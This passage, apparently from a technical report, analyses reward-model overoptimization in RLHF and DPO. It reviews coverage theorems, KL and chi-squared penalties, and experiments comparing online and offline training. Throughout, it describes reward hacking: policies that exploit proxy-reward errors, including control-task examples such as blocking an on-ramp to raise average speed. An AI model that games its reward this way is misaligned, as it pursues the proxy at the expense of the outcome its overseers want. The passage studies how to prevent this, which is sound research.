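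Kwa and colleagues also show that the problem can arise when drift is not measured by KL. They consider a policy that samples from π_ref but keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward, the average true reward returns to its starting level as the threshold rises. If the error is still independent but has a very light tail, and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit.

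The theorem shows that bad policies with high penalized reward exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary penalized training is more likely to increase both proxy reward and KL, which could still improve the true reward. They worry more about setups that adjust β to hold KL near a target. In those setups, a policy can raise its proxy reward by making rare exploits more extreme, and it can make room for them within the KL target by letting the quality of its ordinary responses fall.

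The heavy-tailed construction requires unbounded rewards. The theorems for χPO and InferenceTimePessimism assume rewards between 0 and R, so their argument against KL does not depend on heavy tails.

### The tails of real reward models

Any reward model with a limited input length has a maximum score, so the distribution of its scores cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The distribution can still behave like a heavy-tailed one over the range that matters. Kwa and colleagues looked for this behavior in two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha.

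They scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens, then had Llama 7B-chat generate 16,000 responses of up to 133 tokens and scored those with Starling. The OpenAssistant scores on random text and the Starling scores on Llama's responses both looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The Llama responses matter more, because a real reference policy does not produce random tokens.

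Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the team also searched for high-scoring strings directly, with an algorithm that swaps tokens to raise Starling's score. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's own responses. But Llama would generate it with a probability of about e^(−1340), or 10 nats per token, close to the figure for a string of random tokens. A policy that gave this string 1 percent of the time would raise the average reward by 0.026, but its KL divergence from Llama would be 13.35 nats.

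The dangerous condition did not appear in these models, but the evidence is limited. A sample of 16,000 is too small to reveal an exploit that π_ref produces once in a million responses, and the search for high scores did not account for how likely the text was. Kwa and colleagues also expect that future reward sources could have heavy-tailed errors, since heavy tails are common in real-world data.

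Light-tailed error does not make a KL penalty safe either. The guarantee for light tails, that the true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero, requires the error to be independent of the true reward, and Kwa and colleagues say this independence seems to fail in practice. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward peaked and then fell, which light-tailed, independent error would not cause. Errors that depend on the kind of response are a more likely explanation of the decline than heavy tails.

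### A guarantee based on correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, make a weaker assumption about the proxy. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere the proxy can be arbitrarily wrong. The definition covers both hand-written and learned rewards. If a learned reward's mean squared error under π_ref is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then r is at least 1 − ε.

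Under one definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This is stricter than the test for overoptimization, since gold reward can fall well below its peak and still stay above its starting point.

Let G be the policy's gain in average true reward over π_ref, measured in standard deviations of the true reward under π_ref. Let Ĝ be the same quantity for the proxy. Their theorem is

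G ≥ (1/r) × [ Ĝ − √( (1 − r²)(C^π − 1) ) ].

The proof uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality again. It standardizes both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 under π_ref, then subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy. Under π_ref, the remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward and has mean 0 and variance 1 − r², so its average under π is at most √(1 − r²) × √(C^π − 1). This average equals Ĝ − rG, and rearranging gives the theorem.

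Suppose r = 0.9 and training raises the proxy by 0.6 standard deviations. If C^π = 1.5, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.32 standard deviations. If C^π = 5, the theorem allows a fall of up to 0.30 standard deviations.

Unlike the offline guarantees, this result involves no sample size or comparator policy. It guarantees improvement over π_ref when the right side is positive, which a developer can check during training if they can estimate r from reference samples. But the right side may never be positive, since for every r below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy improves on π_ref in both rewards but no policy makes the bound positive.

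The theorem suggests maximizing the average proxy reward minus β√(C^π − 1), where β is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. The penalty should therefore be stronger when the proxy is less reliable. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

Coverage limits the damage from reward errors even if training uses a different penalty. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) applies the basic coverage inequality, with its factor of √C^π, to training with a KL penalty. It also studies the common practice of clipping each log density ratio to stabilize training. Clipping limits the penalty on any single response, so it further weakens the KL penalty on responses that π_ref almost never gives.

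### Four control environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in four control problems in which optimizing the proxy alone leads to reward hacking:

- In a traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed and the true reward is short commutes. The hacking policy parks a car on the on-ramp so that highway traffic can speed past.
- In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out the political cost.
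- In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, the policy doses insulin, and the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
- In a small gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also pays it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears watered.

In these problems, a small change in actions can lead to very different states. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time may choose almost the same actions as the reference policy while the patient's glucose drifts far out of range. The theorem therefore defines C^π on the occupancy measure, the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits over time. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on action probabilities alone cannot guarantee improvement in general, for any of the usual divergences.

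The table shows the median true reward over five random seeds, with standard deviations, at the best β for each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 ± 3.53 | −29.57 ± 6.86 | −599.0 ± 1.6 | 2.35 ± 0.14 |
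| KL on actions | −1.33 ± 0.05 | −12.20 ± 0.06 | −73.4 ± 8.3 | 6.33 ± 0.11 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 ± 0.10 | −12.29 ± 0.05 | −74.8 ± 11.8 | 6.24 ± 0.09 |
| KL on states | −1.34 ± 22.6 | −10.24 ± 0.54 | −58.4 ± 3.4 | 7.62 ± 0.06 |
| Chi-squared on states | −2.18 ± 0.38 | −10.68 ± 0.15 | −54.7 ± 1.0 | 9.07 ± 0.06 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 ± 0.06 | −11.73 ± 0.19 | −48.9 ± 0.5 | 7.32 ± 0.28 |
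| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 ± 0.05 | −11.17 ± 0.17 | −47.6 ± 0.6 | 9.17 ± 0.11 |

(The paper's summary table gives lower gridworld scores for KL on states and on states and actions, 7.07 and 6.86. Its full results contain the better ones used here, at β = 0.08.)

The results match the theorem's ordering when the penalty acts on states and actions together, which is where the theorem applies most directly. In that case, chi-squared beats KL in all four environments, by the widest margin in the gridworld. When the penalty acts on states alone, each divergence does better in two environments, although KL's result in traffic varies enormously between seeds. When it acts on action probabilities alone, the two perform about equally. In the glucose and pandemic problems, measuring drift on the states that the policy reaches matters more than the choice of divergence.

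Tuning probably did not favor chi-squared, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried 7 values of β for it in each environment and 13 or 14 for KL, and chose the best value by true reward in both cases. They did not report how far the resulting policies drifted from the reference policy, so their results compare tuned penalties without matching the policies for drift.

The theorem was less successful at predicting how strong the penalty should be. With the chi-squared penalty on states and actions, the best β was 0.2 times the proxy's standard deviation in three environments and 0.02 times in the pandemic simulator. The formula gives those strengths for correlations of 0.98 and 0.9998. In the glucose problem, the strongest penalty tested, one standard deviation, gave a true reward of −113.3, well below the reference policy's. A heavy penalty should at worst keep the policy near its starting point,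 so this failure probably comes from the implementation, which estimates the density ratios with a second network and clips that network's output.

### The language-model experiment

When a chatbot answers one prompt with one response, there are no later states, so penalties on actions and on occupancy are equivalent and the only remaining choice is which divergence to use.

The reference policy in this experiment was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model fine-tuned on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions and responses. The proxy was a 70-million-parameter reward model trained on AlpacaFarm's preference data, and the gold reward was an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3. Unlike in Gao and colleagues' design, the gold model does not appear to have labeled the proxy's training data, so part of the gap between their scores may be disagreement that overoptimization did not cause.

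Laidlaw and colleagues trained with PPO at the same nine values of β for both penalties. The reference policy had a gold reward of 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16. The table gives medians over five seeds, with standard deviations.

| β | Chi-squared | KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00008 | 9.20 ± 0.68 | 8.80 ± 2.24 |
| 0.00025 | 14.05 ± 3.27 | 9.48 ± 1.02 |
| 0.0008 | **16.94 ± 0.07** | 8.84 ± 0.42 |
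| 0.0025 | 16.84 ± 0.08 | 14.22 ± 2.81 |
| 0.008 | 16.71 ± 0.11 | 12.73 ± 2.75 |
| 0.025 | 16.59 ± 0.11 | **16.81 ± 0.27** |
| 0.08 | 16.43 ± 0.07 | 16.52 ± 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 16.22 ± 0.10 | 16.33 ± 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 16.13 ± 0.10 | 16.25 ± 0.13 |

At the best β for each penalty, chi-squared improved on the reference policy by 0.57 and KL improved on it by 0.44, a difference smaller than the spread between KL's seeds. But chi-squared was much less sensitive to the choice of β. Its median beat the reference policy at five values spanning a factor of 100, while KL's did so at only two neighboring values. Likewise, χPO and DPO had similar peaks, but a poor setting hurt χPO much less.

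Laidlaw and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini compare the policies trained at the best β with the reference policy. The median win rate was 52.8 percent for chi-squared and 51.5 percent for KL. All five chi-squared runs fell between 52.0 and 54.0 percent, but one KL run won only 11.9 percent of its comparisons.

The gold reward does not seem to reflect that failure. The KL runs had a median gold reward of 16.81 and a standard deviation of 0.27, so none can have scored much below 16.0, which is close to the reference policy's score and far above the 9.16 of unpenalized training. Laidlaw and colleagues mention elsewhere that heavy optimization could hack the gold model too. A small lead in gold reward is therefore weak evidence here, and the collapsed run is a stronger reason to prefer chi-squared.

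The KL side of the comparison has a further problem. For each sampled response with density ratio z, the KL version adds β(log z + 1/z − 1) to the PPO loss. The average of log z + 1/z − 1 under π is the reverse KL, but its average gradient differs from the reverse KL's gradient when training treats the samples as fixed. The gradient of log z then averages to zero, so only the 1/z term has any effect. Tang, Yoon and colleagues prove in *RSPO* (2026) that the average gradient of that term is the gradient of the forward KL, which is the average of −log z under π_ref.

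Forward KL is the supervised loss from DPO+SFT, up to a constant, so it does little to stop a policy from inflating a rare response. The chi-squared loss, β(z + 1/z − 2), also contains the 1/z term. By the same reasoning, the experiment compared forward KL alone with forward KL plus chi-squared. (PPO usually makes several updates per batch, and the equivalence is exact only for the first.)

The result therefore supports adding a chi-squared penalty, but it is weak evidence on whether chi-squared beats the reverse KL penalty that developers normally intend to use. The difference in tolerance also fits this reading, because the ideal policy's largest density ratio grows only in proportion to 1/β under the chi-squared penalty, whereas a weak forward KL penalty sets no such cap. Laidlaw and colleagues report no drift for these runs either. A plot like Gao and colleagues', showing gold reward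 against KL for each penalty, would show whether chi-squared gives a higher gold reward at the same KL or only makes it easier to stop in the right place.

### Several divergences in self-play

RSPO does test reverse KL, but in self-play training. The policy generates several responses to each prompt, a preference model compares them in pairs, and an update moves the policy toward responses that beat its own recent ones. The proxy is this preference model instead of a reward function. Tang and colleagues used PairRM, which has 0.4 billion parameters, and about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts split over three rounds.

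Without a penalty, this training overoptimized. In a nine-round run starting from Mistral-7B, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 peaked at 29.2 percent in round 3 and fell to 22.9 percent in round 8, while responses grew about 50 percent longer.

The table shows Mistral-7B after three rounds with different penalties. ArmoRM is a reward model that was not used in training. Self-BLEU measures how similar a model's responses to the same prompt are, so a lower score means more variety.

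| Penalty | β | AlpacaEval (%) | ArmoRM | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.5 | 0.716 | 0.758 |
| Chi-squared | 0.1 | 30.0 | 0.713 | 0.739 |
| Reverse KL | 0.5 | 34.2 | 0.718 | 0.691 |
| Forward and reverse KL | 0.1 and 0.5 | 35.4 | 0.719 | 0.714 |

On Llama-3-8B, training without a penalty reached a win rate of 38.8 percent after three rounds. Forward KL alone lowered it to 36.8 percent at β = 0.01 and 36.6 percent at β = 0.1. Reverse KL raised it to 43.7 percent, and the mixture raised it to 41.8 percent.

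Reverse KL did better than chi-squared, although coverage theory suggests the opposite order. Unlike in Gao and colleagues' result, the penalty also did more than imitate early stopping. Stopping the unpenalized Mistral run at its best round would have given 29.2 percent, 5 points less than reverse KL achieved. However, AlpacaEval is not a gold reward, and the ArmoRM scores, which come closer to one, differ by less than 0.01 across all the penalties. The paper gives no error bars, but with 805 prompts, a single win rate has a standard error of up to about 1.7 points. An error of that size could account for the gap between chi-squared and no penalty, but probably not for the gain from reverse KL.

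RSPO's own theorem guarantees that training converges to the equilibrium of the penalized game. The theorem concerns the proxy's preferences, so it doesn't limit overoptimization. It requires the penalty to curve at least as sharply as negative entropy, whose curvature for a response with probability π is 1/π. Reverse KL has exactly this curvature. Forward KL's curvature is π_ref/π², which is too small whenever a response is more likely than it was under π_ref. Tang and colleagues attribute forward KL's lower win rates to this.

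They say chi-squared meets the condition, but its curvature is 1/π_ref, which is too small whenever a response has become less likely than under the reference policy. χPO's derivation also had a problem with such responses, which Huang and colleagues solved by adding a KL term. So the penalties that meet RSPO's condition, up to a constant factor, are reverse KL and mixtures that include it, and these scored best.

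The chi-squared penalty may also have had little effect in these runs. Tang and colleagues clipped its gradient at 10 to prevent instability, which weakens the penalty at the extreme ratios where it is supposed to matter most. The chi-squared policy's win rate and Self-BLEU stayed close to those of the unpenalized run, as expected if the penalty was weak. The team tuned β for each penalty but did not report how far any policy drifted from π_ref, so the chi-squared policy may have drifted further than the reverse KL policy.

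## Does poor data coverage explain why offline training degrades?

DPO and KL-penalized reinforcement learning have the same optimal policy in theory and learn from the same preference pairs. DPO trains offline, using only the recorded responses, while reinforcement learning trains online, using fresh responses from the current policy. Many theorists attribute DPO's early decline to poor coverage, since its loss doesn't measure what the policy does with responses missing from the data. Researchers have tested this explanation by changing the data.

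### A reward that is accurate only on the data

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) assume a learned reward with mean squared error ε² under π_ref, and they include the KL penalty in their measure of a policy's quality. For DPO, they bound the shortfall in quality by a constant times ε times the largest density ratio that any policy in the class gives to any response, which makes this an all-policy guarantee. For reinforcement learning with a bounded proxy reward, the bound depends only on the largest ratio among policies within a certain KL divergence of π_ref.

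They also show that weaker coverage is not enough for DPO. In their counterexample, π_ref produces only the first two of three responses. Suppose DPO's implicit reward is too low by ε on both of these. Each then has exp(−ε/β) times its ideal probability, and the rest goes to the third response. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the third response, which nobody rated, gets 63 percent of the probability. Its density ratio is infinite, and so is the KL penalty. The error does not change DPO's loss, because the loss only compares the first two responses with each other.

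A language model gives every response some probability, so the penalty would be finite in practice, but the problem remains. If π_ref produced the third response once in a million draws, the reverse KL would be about 8, and the error on that response would hardly affect the average error under π_ref. Reinforcement learning would sample the third response often enough to measure the drift and penalize it. This works only if the proxy is bounded, because an unlimited score for the third response would outweigh any penalty.

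But the difference between the two bounds can be small. If learned rewards span a range of 1 and β = 0.05, the theorem limits the KL divergence of the policy trained with reinforcement learning from π_ref to 20. Suppose the rarest response has a probability of e^(−300) under π_ref, roughly that of 30 random tokens. A policy can give that response almost 7 percent of the time within this limit, so the largest density ratio is only about 15 times smaller than without a KL limit. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their coefficient can be exponentially large. They conjecture that KL-penalized reinforcement learning has no useful single-policy guarantee, for the same reason that Huang and colleagues replaced reverse KL in χPO.

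### Adding fresh samples to DPO

Their hybrid method, HyPO, keeps DPO's loss on the recorded pairs and adds a reverse KL penalty. It estimates the penalty from new responses generated by the policy, which need no labels. The table gives results on TL;DR summarization after one epoch, with GPT-4 as the judge and standard deviations over three seeds.

| Model | Method | Win rate (%) | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
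| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2 ± 2.5 | 44.9 ± 1.3 |
| | HyPO | 46.4 ± 2.4 | 27.1 ± 2.3 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4 ± 0.4 | 69.0 ± 3.1 |
| | HyPO | 50.5 ± 1.9 | 49.0 ± 4.2 |

HyPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO and had a higher win rate, as the theory suggests. But the table does not compare the methods at the same KL divergence, so a larger β might have given DPO some of the same benefit. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HyPO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 26.0 to 30.7 percent, while DPO raised it to 28.4 percent. DPO lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

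HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO on summarization. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that their theory may not explain every advantage of online training. They suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better than the one implicit in a policy.

### Early peaks and unseen responses

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* shows that the decline is widespread among offline methods. It compares DPO, IPO and SLiC. IPO uses a squared loss to push the gap between the two log density ratios toward a fixed target, while SLiC's loss stops widening the gap once it is large enough. The experiment used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained on TL;DR at seven values of β.

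With all three losses, GPT-4 win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. Most runs with a weak penalty peaked in the first quarter of an epoch. The smallest model drifted furthest and began to decline almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization under IPO. A quadratic in the square root of KL fitted these curves about as well as Gao and colleagues' formula, so the results are stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for any particular formula.

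According to the paper, the loss has many minimizers because there are far more possible responses than comparisons. Suppose the data contains two responses, and each beats the other once. If π_ref gives them equal probability, the DPO loss is minimized by any policy that also gives them equal probability. That includes a policy that splits all its probability between the two, as well as one that gives nearly all of it to a third response and splits the rest equally between them.

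In a toy experiment, a small recurrent network learned from a single preference between two paths through a tree. All three losses moved substantial probability to paths that appeared in neither the preference data nor the example paths used for fine-tuning. This shows that offline training can produce such drift, but not that unseen responses caused the drop in summary quality. Larger models also overoptimized less, even though all model sizes were trained on the same preference pairs and a larger model can represent more policies, which should make all-policy coverage worse if anything.

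In the same experiments, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward predicted the win rate among models of the same size. This is a problem for any theory based on how well the policy fits the preference data.

### Training offline on an online run's data

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested coverage more directly. Its Google DeepMind team, which is not the team behind RSPO, trained an 11-billion-parameter gold preference model on human comparisons and used it to relabel the data. The offline method trained a 770-million-parameter policy on these labels with the IPO loss. The online method first trained a proxy preference model, the same size as the policy, on the same labels. It then applied the IPO loss to pairs sampled from the current policy and labeled by the proxy.

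The experiments compared online and offline training on four tasks: summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chat Arena conversations. Quality was the trained policy's win rate against a fixed strong policy, as judged by the gold model. Both methods overoptimized. Online training generally won more often at the same KL and reached a higher peak on every task, although the difference in peaks was small for harmlessness and Chat Arena. The online method used one fixed configuration, while the offline method had several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths, so tuning did not favor the online method.

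One hypothesis was that offline training does worse because online training sees a wider range of responses. To test it, the team saved every pair from the online run, about 128,000, and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run almost exactly, because the same starting model receives the same updates, so the team shuffled them. If coverage explained the gap, the policy trained on the shuffled pairs should have been about as good as the online one.

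On most tasks, poor data coverage did not explain the degradation. Training on the shuffled data improved little on training with the ordinary offline dataset, and the gap with online training remained. The exception was Chat Arena, where training on the shuffled data came much closer to the online result. A little shuffling did no harm on any task, but more thorough shuffling lowered the win rate at a given KL divergence.

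Another hypothesis was that offline training degrades because the recorded responses are poor. To test this, the team sampled both responses in each pair from the final online policy, which had a high win rate, and labeled them with the gold model. The offline policy trained on these pairs improved only slightly on its starting point and did no better than one trained on the original dataset, although better responses should have helped if the hypothesis were right.

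Further tests varied which policies supplied the two responses in each pair. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked better than pairs drawn entirely from later policies. A larger quality gap between the two responses did not help by itself.

The team also considered explanations that did not involve the data:

- Classification accuracy. Proxy preference models ranked pairs more accurately than policies did, so better ranking might have produced better responses. But among offline policies, accuracy had little relation to win rate. Online policies ranked the original pairs no better than chance and still wrote better responses.
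- The contrastive loss. IPO pushes one response up relative to another, which might cause trouble offline. The team replaced it with supervised training on the winner of each pair. The gap remained on two of three tasks, but with this loss the shuffled data matched online training.
- Model size. If small policies were the problem, larger ones should have closed the gap. With policies of up to 11 billion parameters, the shuffled data came closer to online performance on two of three tasks. The ordinary offline dataset caught up more slowly.

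Nguyen and colleagues summarize this work as showing that coverage and data quality cannot convincingly explain the gap. The original paper's abstract is worded similarly, but says that neither can do so "by itself". The summary also omits that coverage explained much more on Chat Arena, with the supervised loss and with the larger policies. The result for larger policies matters most for current practice, since 770 million parameters is small for a language model.

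### What the shuffled data covers

A theorist could reply that variety is not the same as coverage, which the theorems measure with density ratios. By that measure, the shuffled data covers the final online policy very well, because it is an equal mixture of responses from every stage of the run. If the policy changed little during the last quarter of training, its density ratio to the mixture is at most about 4. A method with a single-policy guarantee and enough data should therefore have come close to the online policy. IPO has no such guarantee. Song and colleagues prove that it needs all-policy coverage, as DPO does, and 128,000 pairs cannot come close to covering every response a language model might give.

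The failure on shuffled data shows that covering a good policy is not enough for IPO in practice, but it does not contradict the theorem. The all-policy coefficient does little to explain the differences between tasks because it is very large for all of them. A more informative test would be to train a pessimistic method whose guarantee allows data from any source, such as POWER, on the shuffled data. If that method also failed to match online training, poor coverage would be a much less convincing explanation.

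Shuffling the data changed the trained policy, which points to a cause other than poor coverage. The loss over the full dataset has the same minimizers in any order, so a theorem about the minimizer gives the same result for ordered and shuffled data. The policies differed because training takes a limited number of steps, and the outcome depends on the order of the updates. Online training compares responses that the policy is currently likely to produce. After shuffling, many early updates involve responses that the policy would almost never produce at that stage.

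The result for high-quality data fits the coverage explanation better than its listing among the rejected hypotheses suggests. Comparisons between two strong responses show which is better, but not that both are better than the starting model's usual answers. The data barely covers those answers, so it contains little information about the first improvements training needs to make.

Tang and colleagues call this result a failure of theory, because IPO's ideal policy should improve on the policy that generated the data. They suspect the failure comes from assuming full support, since real data covers only a small part of the possible responses. But IPO's objective also penalizes KL divergence from the starting model. Comparing the two policies under that objective shows only that the ideal policy's win rate against the data's policy is at least 0.5 − β × KL, where KL is the divergence of the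 data's policy from the starting model. At β = 0.1, this bound is negative once the KL exceeds 5, so it guarantees nothing. The theory may therefore not have predicted an improvement even with full support.

Density ratios can also make coverage look worse than it is. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses, where the middle response's features are the average of the other two's. Suppose the rewards are 10, 5.5 and 1, and the data compares only the middle response with the worst. Fitting a reward that is linear in the features gives the middle response a lead of 4.5 over the worst, which correctly implies that the unseen best response leads the middle one by another 4.5. The data is therefore enough to identify the best response, even though that response has an infinite density ratio to the data. (The rewards printed in the paper make the unseen response the worst one, so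 the roles are reversed here to give the intended result.)

One experiment used 100 responses described by 16 features, with comparisons among only 50 of them. DPO and online reinforcement learning both made the best response more likely, although it was not in the comparisons, even as the preferred responses in the data became less likely. A fall in the probability of preferred responses therefore does not always indicate failure. When the responses shared no features, DPO still shifted probability to unseen ones, but the data provided no information about which of those were good. Language models lie somewhere between these cases, and nobody knows which features to use to measure their coverage.

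### Retraining the reward model as the policy moves

If the policy's drift away from the data makes the proxy inaccurate, refitting the proxy for the current policy should help. Tang and colleagues found that their proxy became less accurate on the online policy's responses as training continued. Ackermann and colleagues tested a way to refit the proxy without new labels. Their method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM), trains a policy with PPO, then retrains the reward model on the original pairs. It weights these pairs, as in importance-weighted DPO, to favor those that the current policy is more likely to produce. PPO then continues with the new reward model.

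They first illustrated the idea with a two-dimensional action and a reward model too small to fit the whole true reward. Under ordinary PPO, the reward model became inaccurate as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then fell. Reweighting restored the reward model's accuracy near the current policy, and after three rounds the policy was close to optimal. The reward model's small size matters because a model that could represent the true reward everywhere would not have to trade accuracy in one region for accuracy in another, and enough data would make it accurate wherever the policy went.

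For summarization, the starting policy generated about 278,000 pairs, and an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled them. The table gives win rates in percent against reference summaries, judged by the same model. OCRM used three rounds of reward modeling. The first row averages three seeds, and the others come from single runs.

| Policy | Before training | DPO | PPO or GRPO | OCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
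| Pythia, 1 billion | 17.8 | 43.7 | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 31.6 | 76.1 | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 28.1 | 64.8 | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 27.5 | 70.3 | 64.9 | 79.8 |

The largest model was trained with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt. OCRM did best in every row. Ordinary online training did better than DPO with the two smaller models but worse with the two larger ones, so the advantage it had in Tang and colleagues' experiments does not always hold. DPO also did better than the online methods when preference data was scarce.

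Most of OCRM's gain may come from updating the reference policy for the KL penalty rather than from correcting the reward model. After each round, the method measures the penalty from the current policy instead of the original one, which lets the policy move further. In an ablation with one seed, ordinary PPO won 59.6 percent of comparisons. Updating the reference policy without changing the reward model raised this to 67.5 percent, and the full method reached 68.6 percent after two rounds and 71.7 after three. The update therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the gain after three rounds. Weakening the original KL penalty also helped PPO, but not enough to match OCRM.

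The weights were also almost uniform, because Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001 to keep the variance manageable. A pair that has become a trillion times more likely gets only about 3 percent more weight. Exponents up to 30 times larger gave similar or slightly lower win rates. If reweighting were responsible for the improvement, stronger weights should probably have made more difference. The extra gain from retraining could come from using several reward models with different random errors, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit any one of them.

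The language-model results therefore show that the usual PPO setup could be improved, but they are weak evidence that the gain came from correcting for distribution shift. The two-dimensional example is better evidence for that mechanism because it used the full weights, but it was designed to show the effect.

### Coverage that improves during training

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes coverage that changes during training, whereas older theorems treat it as fixed. In each round, its online version of DPO samples a new batch of pairs from the current policy, gets them labeled and refits the policy. If the first batch is large enough, the next policy is closer to the ideal one. Its responses then cover the ideal policy better, so the next batch is more informative.

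The bounds below measure coverage with features, as in Song and colleagues' linear example. Let C be the worst coverage coefficient in the search region, B the radius of that region, and ε the target distance from the ideal policy's parameters. Ignoring constants and minor factors, any offline method needs about C/ε² pairs in the worst case. Online DPO needs log(B/ε) rounds, each with a batch of about C or B²/ε² pairs, whichever is larger. With C = 1,000, B = 5 and ε = 0.1, an offline method needs about 100,000 pairs, while online DPO needs about 10,000, in four rounds of 2,500.

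In experiments on language models, online DPO beat offline DPO and improved steadily from round to round. The result supports the earlier finding that online training helps, but unlike the shuffling test, this comparison cannot isolate the cause.

The theorem does not fully explain the gap that Tang and colleagues measured, because it assumes that each new label reflects true preferences. In their experiment, the online labels came from a proxy trained on the original dataset, so the online run received no new information from the gold model. Kim and colleagues note that with an imperfect source of labels, the policy converges to that source's preferences instead. Better coverage would then help the policy find responses that the proxy ranks highly, including those it ranks highly by mistake. The online advantage must have come from something else, perhaps the proxy's better generalization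 or applying the loss to responses that the policy was producing.

Poor coverage also limits online training at the start. The first batch still needs about C pairs, because a policy that never produces a good response never gets a label for one. *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a 2026 survey, likewise describes online preference optimization as mostly reshaping what a model already does and doing little to widen the range of responses it can give. Kim and colleagues propose mixing the policy's own responses with a fixed set chosen to cover all the features. In theory, this removes the dependence on C and needs only two rounds, but it requires knowing which features matter.

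## How large the bounds are at training scale

How much a coverage coefficient affects a guarantee depends on the amount of data, the size of the policy class and the range of the reward. With numbers from a real experiment, χPO's Theorem 3.1 usually gives a bound larger than the reward range. The calculations below are this report's own unless the text credits a source.

### Theorem 3.1 with numbers

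The leading term of the bound is V e^(2R) √( C log(|Π|/δ) / n ). Huang and colleagues had n = 92,900 comparisons in their summarization experiment. If the reward range R, the limit V on implicit reward differences and the hidden constant all equal 1, and log(|Π|/δ) is 100, the term is 0.24 × √C, which is below 1 only if C is under about 17.

These assumptions favor the theorem. With R = 1, the best possible response beats the worst only 73 percent of the time. If R and V are 3, which means the best response wins 95 percent of the time, the first term exceeds the reward range even at C = 1, and reducing it to that range would take 16 million comparisons. Filtering the policy class guarantees only V = 2R, and V = 2 lowers the limit on C from 17 to about 4. A complexity of 100 means that 140 bits, or about nine 16-bit numbers, are enough to identify any policy in the class. With the best β,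 the theorem's other two terms are each as large as the first, so the whole bound is below 1 only if C is under 1.9.

Experiments usually report KL divergence, which sets a minimum for C. The exponential function is convex, so, with z again standing for the density ratio, Jensen's inequality gives

C^π = average of z under π = average of e^(log z) under π ≥ e^(average of log z under π) = e^KL.

A comparator with C below 17 must therefore have a KL below 2.8 nats. The table uses the same generous assumptions and the smallest C that each KL allows.

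| Comparator's KL (nats) | Smallest possible C | Leading term | Comparisons needed to bring it to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.24 | 5,500 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.40 | 15,000 |
| 2.8 | 17 | 1.0 | 93,000 |
| 5 | 148 | 3.0 | 810,000 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 36 | 120 million |
| 30 | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 790,000 | 5.8 × 10¹⁶ |

The last row corresponds to the gold-reward run in which Nguyen and colleagues' importance-weighted DPO settled at a square-root KL of about 5.5.

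The true C can be much larger than e^KL. If log z is normally distributed under π, which is plausible because it is a sum over many tokens, its variance must be twice the KL for the probabilities under π_ref to add up to 1. C is then e^(2·KL), or about 10²⁶ in the last row.

However, C in Theorem 3.1 depends on the comparator, not the trained policy. A trained policy that has drifted 30 nats from π_ref can therefore still have a useful guarantee against a comparator close to π_ref. The last row applies only when the comparator itself is 30 nats from π_ref.

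Comparators with C near 17 can still be good policies. For example, best-of-N sampling with the true reward has a coverage coefficient of exactly N²/(2N − 1), or roughly N/2, if no two responses tie. Best-of-33 therefore has a C of 16.75, and with normally distributed rewards it scores about two standard deviations above π_ref. But at C = 17 the leading term is barely non-vacuous. Reducing it to 0.25 would require a C of about 1.06, which leaves almost no room to improve on π_ref.

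### Counting parameters

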